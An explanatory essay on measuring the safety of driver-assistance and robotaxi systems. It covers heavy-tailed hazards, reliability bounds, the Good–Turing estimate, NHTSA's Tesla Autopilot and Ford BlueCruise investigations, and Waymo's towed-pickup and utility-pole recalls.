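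Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare cases make up a large share of the total. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving vehicles and fixing the failures that occur. A vehicle would also need to detect unfamiliar situations so that it can respond cautiously. In a later newsletter article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he puts much of his hope in remote assistance, in which people advise a vehicle from a distance, provided that companies get serious about how well it works. Remote assistance usually helps only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, which a car that mistakes a chained driveway for an open one does not.

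Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and his slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution." Roads probably fall somewhere between his two worlds, with a few dozen fairly common hazards and many rarer ones. The number of rarer hazards matters a great deal for safety regulation. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that industry safety standards emphasize reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, while a vehicle without a human driver has to deal with an open world. A company could handle every hazard it has identified and still have most of its incidents come from hazards it hasn't.

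### An upper limit for hazards that testing missed

In the 1990s, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived a limit on the failure rate that remains after software is tested. The limit, published in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, holds even if nobody knows how rare the remaining faults are. The same reasoning works for road hazards.

Suppose engineers repair each hazard as soon as it causes an incident. A hazard with rate r stays hidden through T test miles with probability exp(−rT). It can only cause trouble later if it stayed hidden, so on average it contributes this much to the incident rate after the test:

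r × exp(−rT)

Hazards of intermediate rarity contribute the most, because the engineers have almost certainly found and repaired the common ones, and the extremely rare ones, though probably missed, seldom cause an incident. Setting the derivative of the expression to zero gives r = 1/T, the rate of a hazard expected to occur once during the test. Such a hazard makes the maximum contribution, 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718.

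The table shows one hazard at various rates after a 20-million-mile test, for a fleet driving 200 million miles a year.

| How often the hazard leads to an incident | Chance that the test missed it | Fleet incidents a year if the test missed it | Average contribution a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 2 million miles | 0.005% | 100 | less than 0.01 |
| Once in 10 million | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| Once in 20 million | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
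| Once in 100 million | 82% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Once in 1 billion | 98% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With N hazards, the limit on the total rate is N/(eT). For 100 hazards and 20 million test miles, that is 1.84 incidents per million miles, or about 370 a year in the fleet if nobody repairs the remaining hazards. In this worst case, each of the 100 hazards has a rate of one incident per 20 million miles. The test reveals about 63 of them, and the other 37 cause 10 incidents a year each.

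The rule of three gave a limit of 30 incidents a year for the same 20 million miles, but it applies only to a test with no incidents. If the test had no incidents from any kind of hazard, that limit covers the fleet's total from all hazards, however many exist. The N/(eT) limit applies to the more usual case in which a test has revealed problems and engineers have repaired them. To apply the rule of three to its total, a developer that has made repairs must restart its count of incident-free miles after the last repair.

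If engineers could fix each remaining hazard perfectly as soon as it caused an incident, the fleet would have at most about 72 incidents in its first year instead of 370, because each hazard could cause only one. But fixes take time, and a fleet with this mileage drives nearly 4 million miles a week in the meantime. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extends the theory to the worst-case chance of getting through a further period without a failure.

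The original theory makes three assumptions besides a known N: each hazard's rate stays constant, repairing one hazard doesn't change the rates of the others, and engineers detect and repair every hazard at its first incident. If they typically need two incidents to work out the cause, the limit doubles. A faulty repair that introduces a new hazard matters less in the long run, because further driving tends to expose the new hazard too. Expansion into a new kind of driving is more serious, because testing has not covered the hazards that exist only there, and the incident rate can jump until the fleet has driven enough miles there.

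Bishop and Bloomfield compared the predicted minimum time between failures with several sets of failure records. In an experiment on three programs with 31 known faults between them, most intervals between failures were longer than the minimum. One was far shorter, because an attempted correction had introduced a new fault. For a telephone switching system, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum. That average fell after long service, apparently when new installations used the software in different ways. A robotaxi company entering a new city also uses its software in a new way, so its failures could become more frequent.

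The limit is usually pessimistic, because real hazards don't all have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that it is about 4.2 times too high if the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five powers of ten. The 370 incidents a year would then be closer to 90. Their paper *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* derives a less pessimistic limit for rates that follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that earlier research had suggested for software faults.

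The formula's weak point is N, the number of faults. Engineers can roughly estimate the number of faults in a program from its length and from experience with similar programs, but nobody has a comparable way to count the kinds of trouble a car can meet on a road. In Koopman's scenario of 100,000 surprises, the formula's upper limit after a billion test miles is 37 incidents per million miles, while the true rate is about one, so the limit is correct but too loose to be useful. Bishop and Bloomfield recognized that in the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would not improve the failure rate at all.

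### Estimating unseen hazards from those seen once

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require knowing N. Alan Turing devised it for codebreaking in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before. They count the species they have caught exactly once. If there are many, there are probably many more they haven't caught.

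For road hazards, the estimate follows from the sum in the previous section. Over T miles, a hazard with rate r causes exactly one incident with probability rT × exp(−rT). Adding this up over all hazards gives the expected number seen exactly once. Adding up r × exp(−rT) gives the average incident rate from hazards that nobody has seen yet. The two sums differ only by the factor T, so:

incident rate from unseen hazards ≈ number of hazards seen exactly once ÷ T

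Suppose a 20-million-mile test has 30 incidents, and 12 of them come from hazards that occurred only once. The estimated rate from unseen hazards is 12 in 20 million miles, or 0.6 per million. At that rate, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would have about 120 incidents a year from hazards that never appeared in the test. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12 in 30, or 40 percent.

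A developer could use the same calculation to tell Koopman's two worlds apart. With 100 kinds of surprise, each would occur about 10 times in a billion miles and almost none would occur just once, so the estimate for unseen hazards would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 incidents would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 0.99 per million miles, which is almost exactly right.

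The Good–Turing estimate is rough when the counts are small. Those 12 hazards could easily have been 8 or 16, which would put the forecast between 80 and 160 incidents a year. After a test with no incidents, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The rule of three is more useful there because it gives an upper limit on the rate. Good–Turing also can't identify the unseen hazards or predict how badly they will hurt people.

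The estimate also depends on leaving hazards unrepaired long enough to occur twice. If engineers fix each one after its first incident, every hazard in the log will appear exactly once, and the calculation will greatly overestimate what remains. Engineers can avoid this by running the old software in simulation on later recordings and counting the incidents it would have had. Alternatively, they can count only the new kinds of incident in the most recent stretch of driving. If the last 5 million miles produced three new hazards, new hazards are appearing at roughly 0.6 per million miles.

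The analyst also has to decide when two incidents involve the same hazard. If one car hits a chain, another a rope and a third a gate, she could record three hazards seen once each, or one hazard (thin barriers) seen three times. The first choice adds three to the number of hazards seen exactly once, while the second adds none. She should settle the categories before looking at the counts. She should also treat the two Phoenix collisions with the same towed truck as one occasion. Otherwise that hazard would count as seen twice instead of once just because two taxis happened to be nearby.

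Waymo's recalls are poor data for estimating the chance that the next incident will involve a new hazard. The recalls for the towed truck, for chains and gates, and for freeway construction zones each concern a different hazard, so a naive calculation from these three would give a 100% chance that the next recall will involve a new one. But one recall can cover many incidents, and its remedy is meant to stop that hazard from recurring. A proper estimate would need a log of individual incidents sorted by hazard, with the miles driven on each version of the software.

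## Encounters, failures and supervision: crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to catch the software's errors, so the crash rate depends on people as well as software. The best-documented American case is Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. NHTSA spent more than two and a half years investigating why cars using it ran into emergency and road maintenance vehicles stopped on or beside highways.

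### Splitting the crash rate

For a supervised system, the crash rate is a product:

crash rate = encounter rate × failure probability per encounter × probability that the driver doesn't step in

Suppose a car using driver assistance comes up behind a stopped emergency vehicle in its lane once every 100,000 miles, and the software fails to slow down one time in 10. That is one failure per million miles. If the driver steps in too late in one of every 1,000 failures, there is one crash per billion miles. A fleet that drives 5 billion assisted miles a year would then have 50,000 encounters, 5,000 failures and 5 crashes.

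A regulator who sees only crash reports learns about the 5 crashes. She would also see 5 if the software failed in one encounter out of 100 and drivers missed one incident out of 100. She couldn't use the reports to tell these two fleets apart, but without drivers, the first would have 5,000 uncaught incidents a year and the second would have 500.

Counting encounters is also difficult. A driver who sees flashing lights half a mile away may take over long before the software has to do anything. That is good driving, but nobody learns whether the software would have braked. If cautious drivers take over in the hardest situations, the remaining encounters make the software look better than it is.

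### The sixteen crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, on August 13, 2021, after eleven Tesla collisions at emergency scenes since January 2018. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. By then, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the agency had dropped a crash in Laguna Beach, California, because the struck vehicle had been standing out of traffic with its lights off. It had also added six crashes, bringing the total to sixteen.

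Three of the six happened after the investigation opened. Tesla had reported two more in reply to an earlier request for information. The last, a 2020 collision with a police vehicle in Texas, was reported under the federal crash-reporting order only in March 2022. (NHTSA places it in El Paso in its summary and in Houston in its list of incidents.) Some of the struck vehicles were not strictly emergency vehicles but crash attenuator trucks, which carry a cushion to protect road crews. The sixteen crashes injured 15 people and killed one. The investigation covered an estimated 830,000 cars, almost every Tesla sold in the United States since the 2014 model year.

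All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, where Autopilot should work best. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene an average of 8 seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels about 820 feet in 8 seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop in just under 400 feet.

In most of the crashes, the forward collision warning sounded only just before impact, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact, when a car traveling at 70 mph would be within about 100 feet of the collision point. These still count as Autopilot crashes under the 30-second rule in the federal reporting order.

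NHTSA had detailed vehicle data for eleven of the crashes. In all eleven, the car registered hands on the wheel, but the driver took no evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the final minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use.

The eleven cases came to NHTSA's attention because they ended in crashes, which largely explains why none of the drivers acted in time. Drivers who braked early enough to avoid a crash are not included, so the cases can't establish whether drivers miss one failure in ten or one in ten thousand. They are much better evidence about Tesla's method of checking on drivers. If drivers can have their hands on the wheel, get no warning and still not react to a fire truck that has been in view for several seconds, then hands on the wheel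 is a poor measure of attention.

### Why a stopped vehicle is hard to detect

A system that can follow traffic for hours could still miss a stopped truck, partly because of how radar works. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching. If a car is going 70 mph, a stopped truck, the overpass behind it and the sign beside it all approach at 70 mph. A car ahead going 60 mph approaches at only 10 mph, so software can easily separate it from the scenery.

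If software treated every stationary radar return as a possible vehicle, it would often brake for nothing. Suppose a car passes ten signs, overpasses and similar objects per mile, and the software mistakes one in 100,000 of them for a stopped vehicle. The car would brake for no reason once every 10,000 miles. If it encountered one real stopped vehicle per 100,000 miles, there would be ten false alarms for every true one, and each false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.

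Ford dealt with this by having its system ignore many stationary objects at highway speed. The system, BlueCruise, is also Level 2, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Above a set speed, BlueCruise's cruise control doesn't slow for stationary vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts that speed at 62 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes but has no enforcement powers, puts it at 65 mph in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The restriction doesn't apply to a car that brakes to a halt in view of the sensors.

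At 70 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control is designed not to respond to a vehicle that is already stopped, so it fails in every such encounter. The crashes are rare because these encounters are rare and drivers usually brake, so rare crashes don't imply that the system rarely fails.

Ford's automatic emergency braking is a separate function and may still brake, but only if the camera and radar together detect a target with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence at high speed, at night, with a stationary target. NHTSA has published no comparable account of how Autopilot processes stationary objects, so it's only a guess that Tesla's software failed for similar reasons.

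Too much braking may have been less harmful than Ford feared, at least in Teslas. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 of them, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). But in two fatal crashes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025, Teslas stopped on highways were hit from behind by other vehicles. Driver assistance was recorded as engaged beforehand. False braking could explain why the Teslas had stopped, but so could a medical emergency or a sleeping driver, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026). Tesla withheld the crash narratives and software versions from the public records, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

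A vehicle ahead can also hide the obstacle until very late. If an assisted car follows a van at 70 mph with a two-second gap, and the van swerves one second before it would have hit a stopped ambulance, the car has three seconds left, or about 310 feet. That isn't enough to stop. A similar obstruction may have contributed to a crash in Philadelphia in March 2024, when a sedan swerved around two stopped cars moments before a Ford using BlueCruise hit them at 72 mph. A car also swerved around the obstacle before a BlueCruise crash in San Antonio a week earlier, but the NTSB concluded that the Ford wasn't directly behind that car and that the stopped Honda had been in clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

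Hazards coming into view late can't explain most of the Tesla crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 frontal crashes of many kinds, including those at emergency scenes.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
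| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In some of the 50 crashes with less than five seconds' warning, the hazard may have come into view late. In the other 59, the driver had time to stop or at least slow down a lot.

Flashing lights are another possible cause. At night, an emergency vehicle's strobe can saturate part of a camera's image, so the vehicle's outline may be clear in one frame and lost in glare in the next. Software that waits for several consistent frames before braking would then react late. In the fall of 2021, Tesla updated Autopilot to detect emergency lights better in low light, and NHTSA asked why the company hadn't issued a recall, according to *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022).

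The update shows that Tesla saw room for improvement, but not that the lights caused the crashes. NHTSA chose the sixteen cases because they happened at emergency scenes, so flashing lights would be common among them even if the lights had no effect on the cameras. A fairer test would send the same car toward the same parked truck many times at night, with the truck's lights off in half the runs, and record the distance at which the software first detects it. Even if the lights made the software fail more often, they might still prevent crashes overall, because they also help alert the driver.

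### How good assistance can weaken supervision

If engineers cut the software's failures to a hundredth of what they were, crashes may fall by less than the hundredfold that the formula seems to imply, because drivers adjust to how the system behaves. A driver whose car misses a stopped vehicle every month will probably keep a foot near the brake. If her car has instead slowed for every queue in three years, she has learned that nothing bad happens when she looks away. Even if she is watching the road, she may wait a second or two to see whether the car will brake by itself.

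The earlier fleet's software fails in one encounter out of 10, and its drivers miss one failure out of 1,000, so there is one crash per 10,000 encounters. If the software improves until it fails only once in 1,000 encounters, but drivers relax until they miss one failure in 50, there is one crash per 50,000 encounters. Software that fails 100 times less often has then made the fleet only five times safer. If drivers relaxed further and missed one failure in five, there would be one crash per 5,000 encounters, twice as many as before the improvement. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer can't measure the software's failure rate in one study and the drivers' miss rate in another, and then multiply the two rates.

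Multiplying the average software failure rate by the average rate at which drivers miss those failures can give the wrong crash rate, even if drivers never change their habits. Suppose half of all encounters happen by day, when the software fails 1 percent of the time and drivers miss 0.1 percent of its failures. At night, the figures are 19 percent and 1.9 percent. Multiplying the averages, 10 percent and 1 percent, gives one crash per 1,000 encounters. Calculating day and night separately gives about 1.8 per 1,000, because the software and the drivers both do worse at night. Something similar may have happened in the San Antonio crash, which took place at 9:48 p.m. The NTSB noted that sparse traffic at that hour would have led the driver to expect a clear road.

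The San Antonio driver had bought his Ford new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he knew BlueCruise well. He said he had been glancing at the center screen for directions to a charging station. The NTSB attributed the crash to his distraction, which it said stemmed from overreliance on the automation.

A camera in the Ford watched the driver's eyes and gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but any brief glance ahead reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked at the screen for four and a half seconds and at the road for half a second could spend 90 percent of the time looking away without an alert. The camera also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, which the NTSB thought relevant to the Philadelphia crash. That driver was also impaired by alcohol and going about 27 mph over the limit, so the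 automation was only part of the problem.

Autopilot relied on drivers' hands, rather than their eyes, to judge whether they were paying attention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Krisher that a driver can easily have a hand on the wheel and be completely disengaged from driving. He added that people can also look straight ahead without taking in what is happening, so watching their eyes helps but doesn't prove they are paying attention.

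NHTSA also criticized how Autopilot responded to drivers who tried to help. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and if the driver persisted, Autosteer, its lane-keeping component, switched off. Other Level 2 systems NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed. Resisting small corrections or switching off in response discourages the involvement that supervision depends on. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" made this worse by suggesting that the driver isn't in control, and it called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that would operate almost anywhere.

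### A crude crash rate

NHTSA published no Autopilot mileage with its findings, though Tesla can calculate it from data its cars send. A rough crash rate therefore requires an assumed mileage. The sixteen crashes took place over about four years. If an average of 400,000 cars were on the road during that time, and each drove 3,000 miles a year with Autopilot on, they covered 4.8 billion Autopilot miles. The table shows the crash rate for that mileage, rounded to 5 billion, and for two other assumed mileages.

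| Assumed Autopilot miles over the four years | Miles per known crash | Miles per crash if half went unreported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 125 million | 63 million |
| 5 billion | 310 million | 160 million |
| 10 billion | 630 million | 310 million |

The estimates range from one crash in 63 million miles to one in 630 million. Chance adds less uncertainty than the missing mileage does, because under the Poisson model sixteen crashes are compatible with an expected count of about 9 to 26.

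Even so, at any of these rates, a test program of a few million miles would almost certainly have had no such crash. Autopilot's fleet was much larger, with about 2 million cars in the United States by December 2023. If each car drove 3,000 assisted miles a year, the fleet would cover 6 billion miles annually. One crash per 310 million miles would then mean about 19 crashes into stopped emergency or maintenance vehicles every year.

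The true number of crashes is probably higher than sixteen, but perhaps not by much. Tesla mostly receives crash data when airbags, seat-belt pretensioners or similar devices fire, and only if the car's antenna survives and has a signal. NHTSA found that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. But a collision with a fire truck at highway speed is much more likely than a typical crash to set off the airbags, and police and journalists are more likely to hear of it, so multiplying the sixteen by five or six would overstate the total.

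Tesla's own safety figures usually give miles driven per deployment of airbags or similar devices, which leaves out less violent crashes. They also can't show how Autopilot compares with unassisted drivers at emergency scenes. That comparison would require the rate at which unassisted drivers hit stopped emergency vehicles on the same highways at the same times of day.

### The recall and the doubts about it

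NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on April 25, 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes reported through August 2023. It set aside about half, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car slid off a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, apparently without realizing it, and the car left its lane.

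The frontal crashes were by far the deadliest, with 13 fatal crashes and 14 deaths. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could determine the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The investigation had begun with crashes into emergency vehicles but had widened to inattentive drivers hitting anything in the road. One fatal crash occurred in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path.

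Tesla had already filed recall 23V-838 on December 12, 2023, covering 2,031,220 vehicles. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and additional checks on drivers. According to Teslarati, some of the checks apply when a driver uses Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approaches traffic controls, and a driver who repeatedly fails to stay engaged eventually loses access to the feature. The checks for other roads could not have prevented the original sixteen crashes, which all happened on controlled-access highways. The recall as a whole was meant to make drivers step in more often, with no promise that the software would detect stopped trucks any better.

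Tesla said in the recall filing that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), and it maintains that its systems require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel. NHTSA similarly told Krisher that every vehicle on sale needs a human driver in control at all times and that state laws hold that driver responsible.

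In its 2022 reply to Tesla, NHTSA argued that a driver's misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly when the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable. Most of the drivers in the emergency-scene crashes had also met the monitoring system's requirements. Whether the driver or the software is blamed matters little for forecasting, because the risk to a road worker is the same. If a fleet's drivers predictably miss one failure in 1,000, the expected number of crashes has to account for those misses.

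On the day it closed the analysis, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, into Tesla's remedy. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, and it was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). When the agency tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, it couldn't identify any difference in when the driver warnings began (PropertyCasualty360, *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*, 2024).

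Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is a lower rate than the 216 crashes of the same three kinds, or about 18 a month, that NHTSA counted in the year before September 2023, but the two counts are not directly comparable. The 216 came from a full review of a year's reports, while the 20 were an early tally for a period when cars were still receiving the update and reports were still arriving. Neither total can show how well the remedy worked without the number of assisted miles driven before and after it.

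By late January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled vehicles, or almost 99 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether their drivers are now attentive. The recall query appears to have still been open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

Concern about inattentive Tesla drivers also continued. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, urged the government to act after NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, as reported in *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*. These online clips are evidence that some drivers can sleep with the system on, but they can't be used to estimate how many do. A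 separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, became an engineering analysis in March 2026 and covered about 3.2 million cars, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* (2026).

### Ford BlueCruise

NHTSA opened its BlueCruise investigation on April 25, 2024, the same day it closed the Autopilot case, because two crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia had killed three people. Both Fords were traveling at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. They hit ordinary cars that had stopped, so the hazard isn't limited to emergency vehicles.

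When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025, it covered 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es and four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), which NHTSA issued that June, still listed four collisions. Ford was amending its answers to the agency's questions some time after August 2025.

The Ford investigation is more informative than the Tesla one in one respect, because NHTSA also gathered reports of events that didn't end in a crash. Across about 2.5 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles with some form of Level 2 assistance, it identified 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports. The non-crash reports included a trend of complaints that the cruise control hadn't slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, so the driver had to brake hard or the emergency braking activated. In some of these incidents, then, the driver did step in. These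 counts can't be used to calculate how often drivers prevented a crash, because many of the reports may concern other problems and most drivers who brake in time never report it.

Ford told CNN that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise," according to KVIA. The crashes are compatible with that finding because Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when traveling above 65 mph. The NTSB criticized Ford for not doing enough about the known limits of its system. The owner's manual didn't specifically warn that the cruise control wouldn't slow for stationary vehicles above that speed. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise hands-free.

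The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and that its driver monitoring add up short distractions over time. The first change would make the car more likely to brake, and the second would make the driver more likely to step in if it didn't. Emergency braking alone probably wouldn't have been enough in these two crashes, because the NTSB judged that they were likely beyond what the Fords' collision avoidance systems could handle. A recent federal safety standard addresses such scenarios.

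Four frontal collisions among 129,222 Fords come to about 3 per 100,000 vehicles, and 211 among 2,031,220 Teslas come to about 10. These rates aren't reliably comparable because the Teslas had been on the road for longer, the number of assisted miles is unknown for both companies, and the companies find out about crashes in different ways. NHTSA thought that Tesla's data connection didn't fully explain why it had more reported crashes than its competitors, and it relied on the circumstances of the crashes rather than a simple comparison of counts.

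Ford's count depends heavily on people telling the company about crashes. It filed 35 Level 2 crash reports between July 2021 and December 2025, and at least 16 of them started with a report from the driver or the driver's representative. Ford listed the car's own data connection as the source of only two, and in one of those, according to the description, the driver had reported the crash. Ford learned of another crash from an inquiry by the NTSB, which has since asked NHTSA to require cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturers of serious crashes automatically.

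## Unusual combinations of ordinary things: a towed truck, a pole, gates and chains

A robotaxi has no driver to step in, so its incident rate depends on how often it meets a hazard and how often the software mishandles it. Three of Waymo's recalls show that both are hard to estimate. The cars hit ordinary things: a pickup, a utility pole, gates and chains. The collisions with the pickup and the pole each required several circumstances to coincide.

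### A pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was improperly driving straight ahead in the center turn lane, and the pickup it was towing stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo coming up from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had riders aboard, all the vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds, and nobody was hurt.

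Driving software predicts where each nearby vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The direction a vehicle points is normally an excellent clue, because cars go where they point and a trailer soon swings into line behind the vehicle pulling it. But this pickup was being towed backwards with its front wheels turned, so it traveled at a steady angle, off to one side of the tow truck. Waymo reported that its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly but did not say what the prediction was. One guess is that the software predicted the pickup would fall in behind the tow truck and clear the lane.

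The company's phrase "exceptionally rare" describes how often its vehicles encounter such a vehicle, not how the software performs when they do. Two Waymos are known to have encountered this pickup, and both hit it. That suggests a high probability of failure per encounter, though the second encounter was nearly a repeat of the first, and the filing would not include a Waymo that passed the pickup safely.

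By mid-February 2024, Waymo's cars had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver, with one known occasion of this kind. Under the Poisson model, one occasion in 10 million miles is compatible with a true rate from one in 1.8 million miles to one in 400 million. We would expect about 20 such occasions a year in a fleet driving 200 million miles a year with the same software, but the number could be as low as one every two years or as high as 110 a year.

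The figure of 20 is probably too high, because nobody would be calculating this rate if the collisions hadn't happened. Suppose there are 300 hazards that each occur once in a billion miles. About three of them will occur in the first 10 million miles, and each will look like a once-in-10-million-mile hazard.

The rarity of a hazard also depends on how narrowly someone describes it. The relevant rate includes every situation the software would get wrong for the same reason. A robotaxi will probably never again encounter a pickup being towed backwards through Phoenix in a center turn lane on a Monday, but most of those details made no difference to the software. Waymo's definition is fairly good in this respect because it covers any towed vehicle that stays at an angle and doesn't track behind the towing vehicle, whatever the city or lane.

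The hazard may still be broader than pickups towed crookedly. On May 13, 2024, four months after Waymo had finished updating its fleet, somebody filmed a Waymo in Phoenix repeatedly leaving its lane as it followed a towed tree. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) includes the video in a list of 31 incidents. A few weeks later, NHTSA asked in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how the software accounts for normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as objects on a trailer. The public documents don't establish whether the tree and the pickup caused errors in the same part of the software. If they did, the hazard is something like "towed things that don't look or move like vehicles," which are much more common than pickups towed crookedly.

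### A pole in an alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) describes an alley with poles along both sides, level with the road instead of on a curb, and yellow lines marking the path for vehicles. NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo's driving eight days earlier. It added the crash to its list within two days, citing a YouTube video because it didn't yet have a crash report number.

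According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo submitted, a collision could occur only if four conditions all held:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and Waymo's map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score."
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
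4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have steered around or stopped for.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the filing. Presumably it estimates how much harm hitting the object would do, so that the car can drive over a plastic bag instead of swerving into the next lane.

An engineer could easily arrive at a tiny probability for the collision by multiplying the probabilities of its four conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first condition holds in 1 pullover out of 10,000. Of all the poles that Waymo's cars pass, 1 in 100 gets a low damage score, 1 in 100 is in the car's path, and 1 in 5 has nothing else around it. The product is 1 in 500 million. If each of Waymo's 15 million rides in 2025 involved two pullovers, one to pick up and one to drop off, the fleet made 30 million pullovers that year. The expected number of collisions would be 0.06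 a year, or one every 17 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the conditions have nothing to do with one another. The correct formula takes each probability among the cases in which the earlier conditions already hold:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

In a narrow alley, the later probabilities could all be much higher. A car that pulls to the side heads straight for the line of poles, and there may be no parked cars or curb to keep it away. The location could also affect the damage score. Most things that stand inside a road are cones or flexible posts, which do little damage, so the software might score a pole there more like a cone. The table compares the two calculations, and its last column adds the possibility that every pole gets a low score.

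| | Unrelated conditions | Conditions that tend to occur together | The same, with a low score for every pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pole inside the road, no hard edge on the map | 1 in 10,000 pullovers | 1 in 10,000 pullovers | 1 in 10,000 pullovers |
| 2. Low damage score | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | always |
| 3. Pole in the car's path | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 4. Nothing else nearby to avoid | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
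| All four, per pullover | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 125,000 |
| Expected collisions in 3 million pullovers | 0.006 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Expected collisions in 30 million pullovers | 0.06 | 24 | 240 |

The expected number of collisions rises 400-fold from the first column to the second, although each condition could be just as rare across the whole city. If the engineer knows nothing about how the conditions are related, the only upper limit she can be sure of is the first probability, 1 in 10,000, or 3,000 collisions a year. The conditions can also be related in a way that makes collisions less likely. For example, a mapping team that takes special care wherever a pole stands in the road would make the first condition rarer where the third is likely.

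The table includes a row for 3 million pullovers because Waymo had made roughly that many by the day of the crash. It had given over a million rides by February 2024. If the conditions were unrelated, the chance of a collision by the day of the crash would have been 0.6 percent. One did happen, so either the conditions tend to occur together or the invented probabilities are too low.

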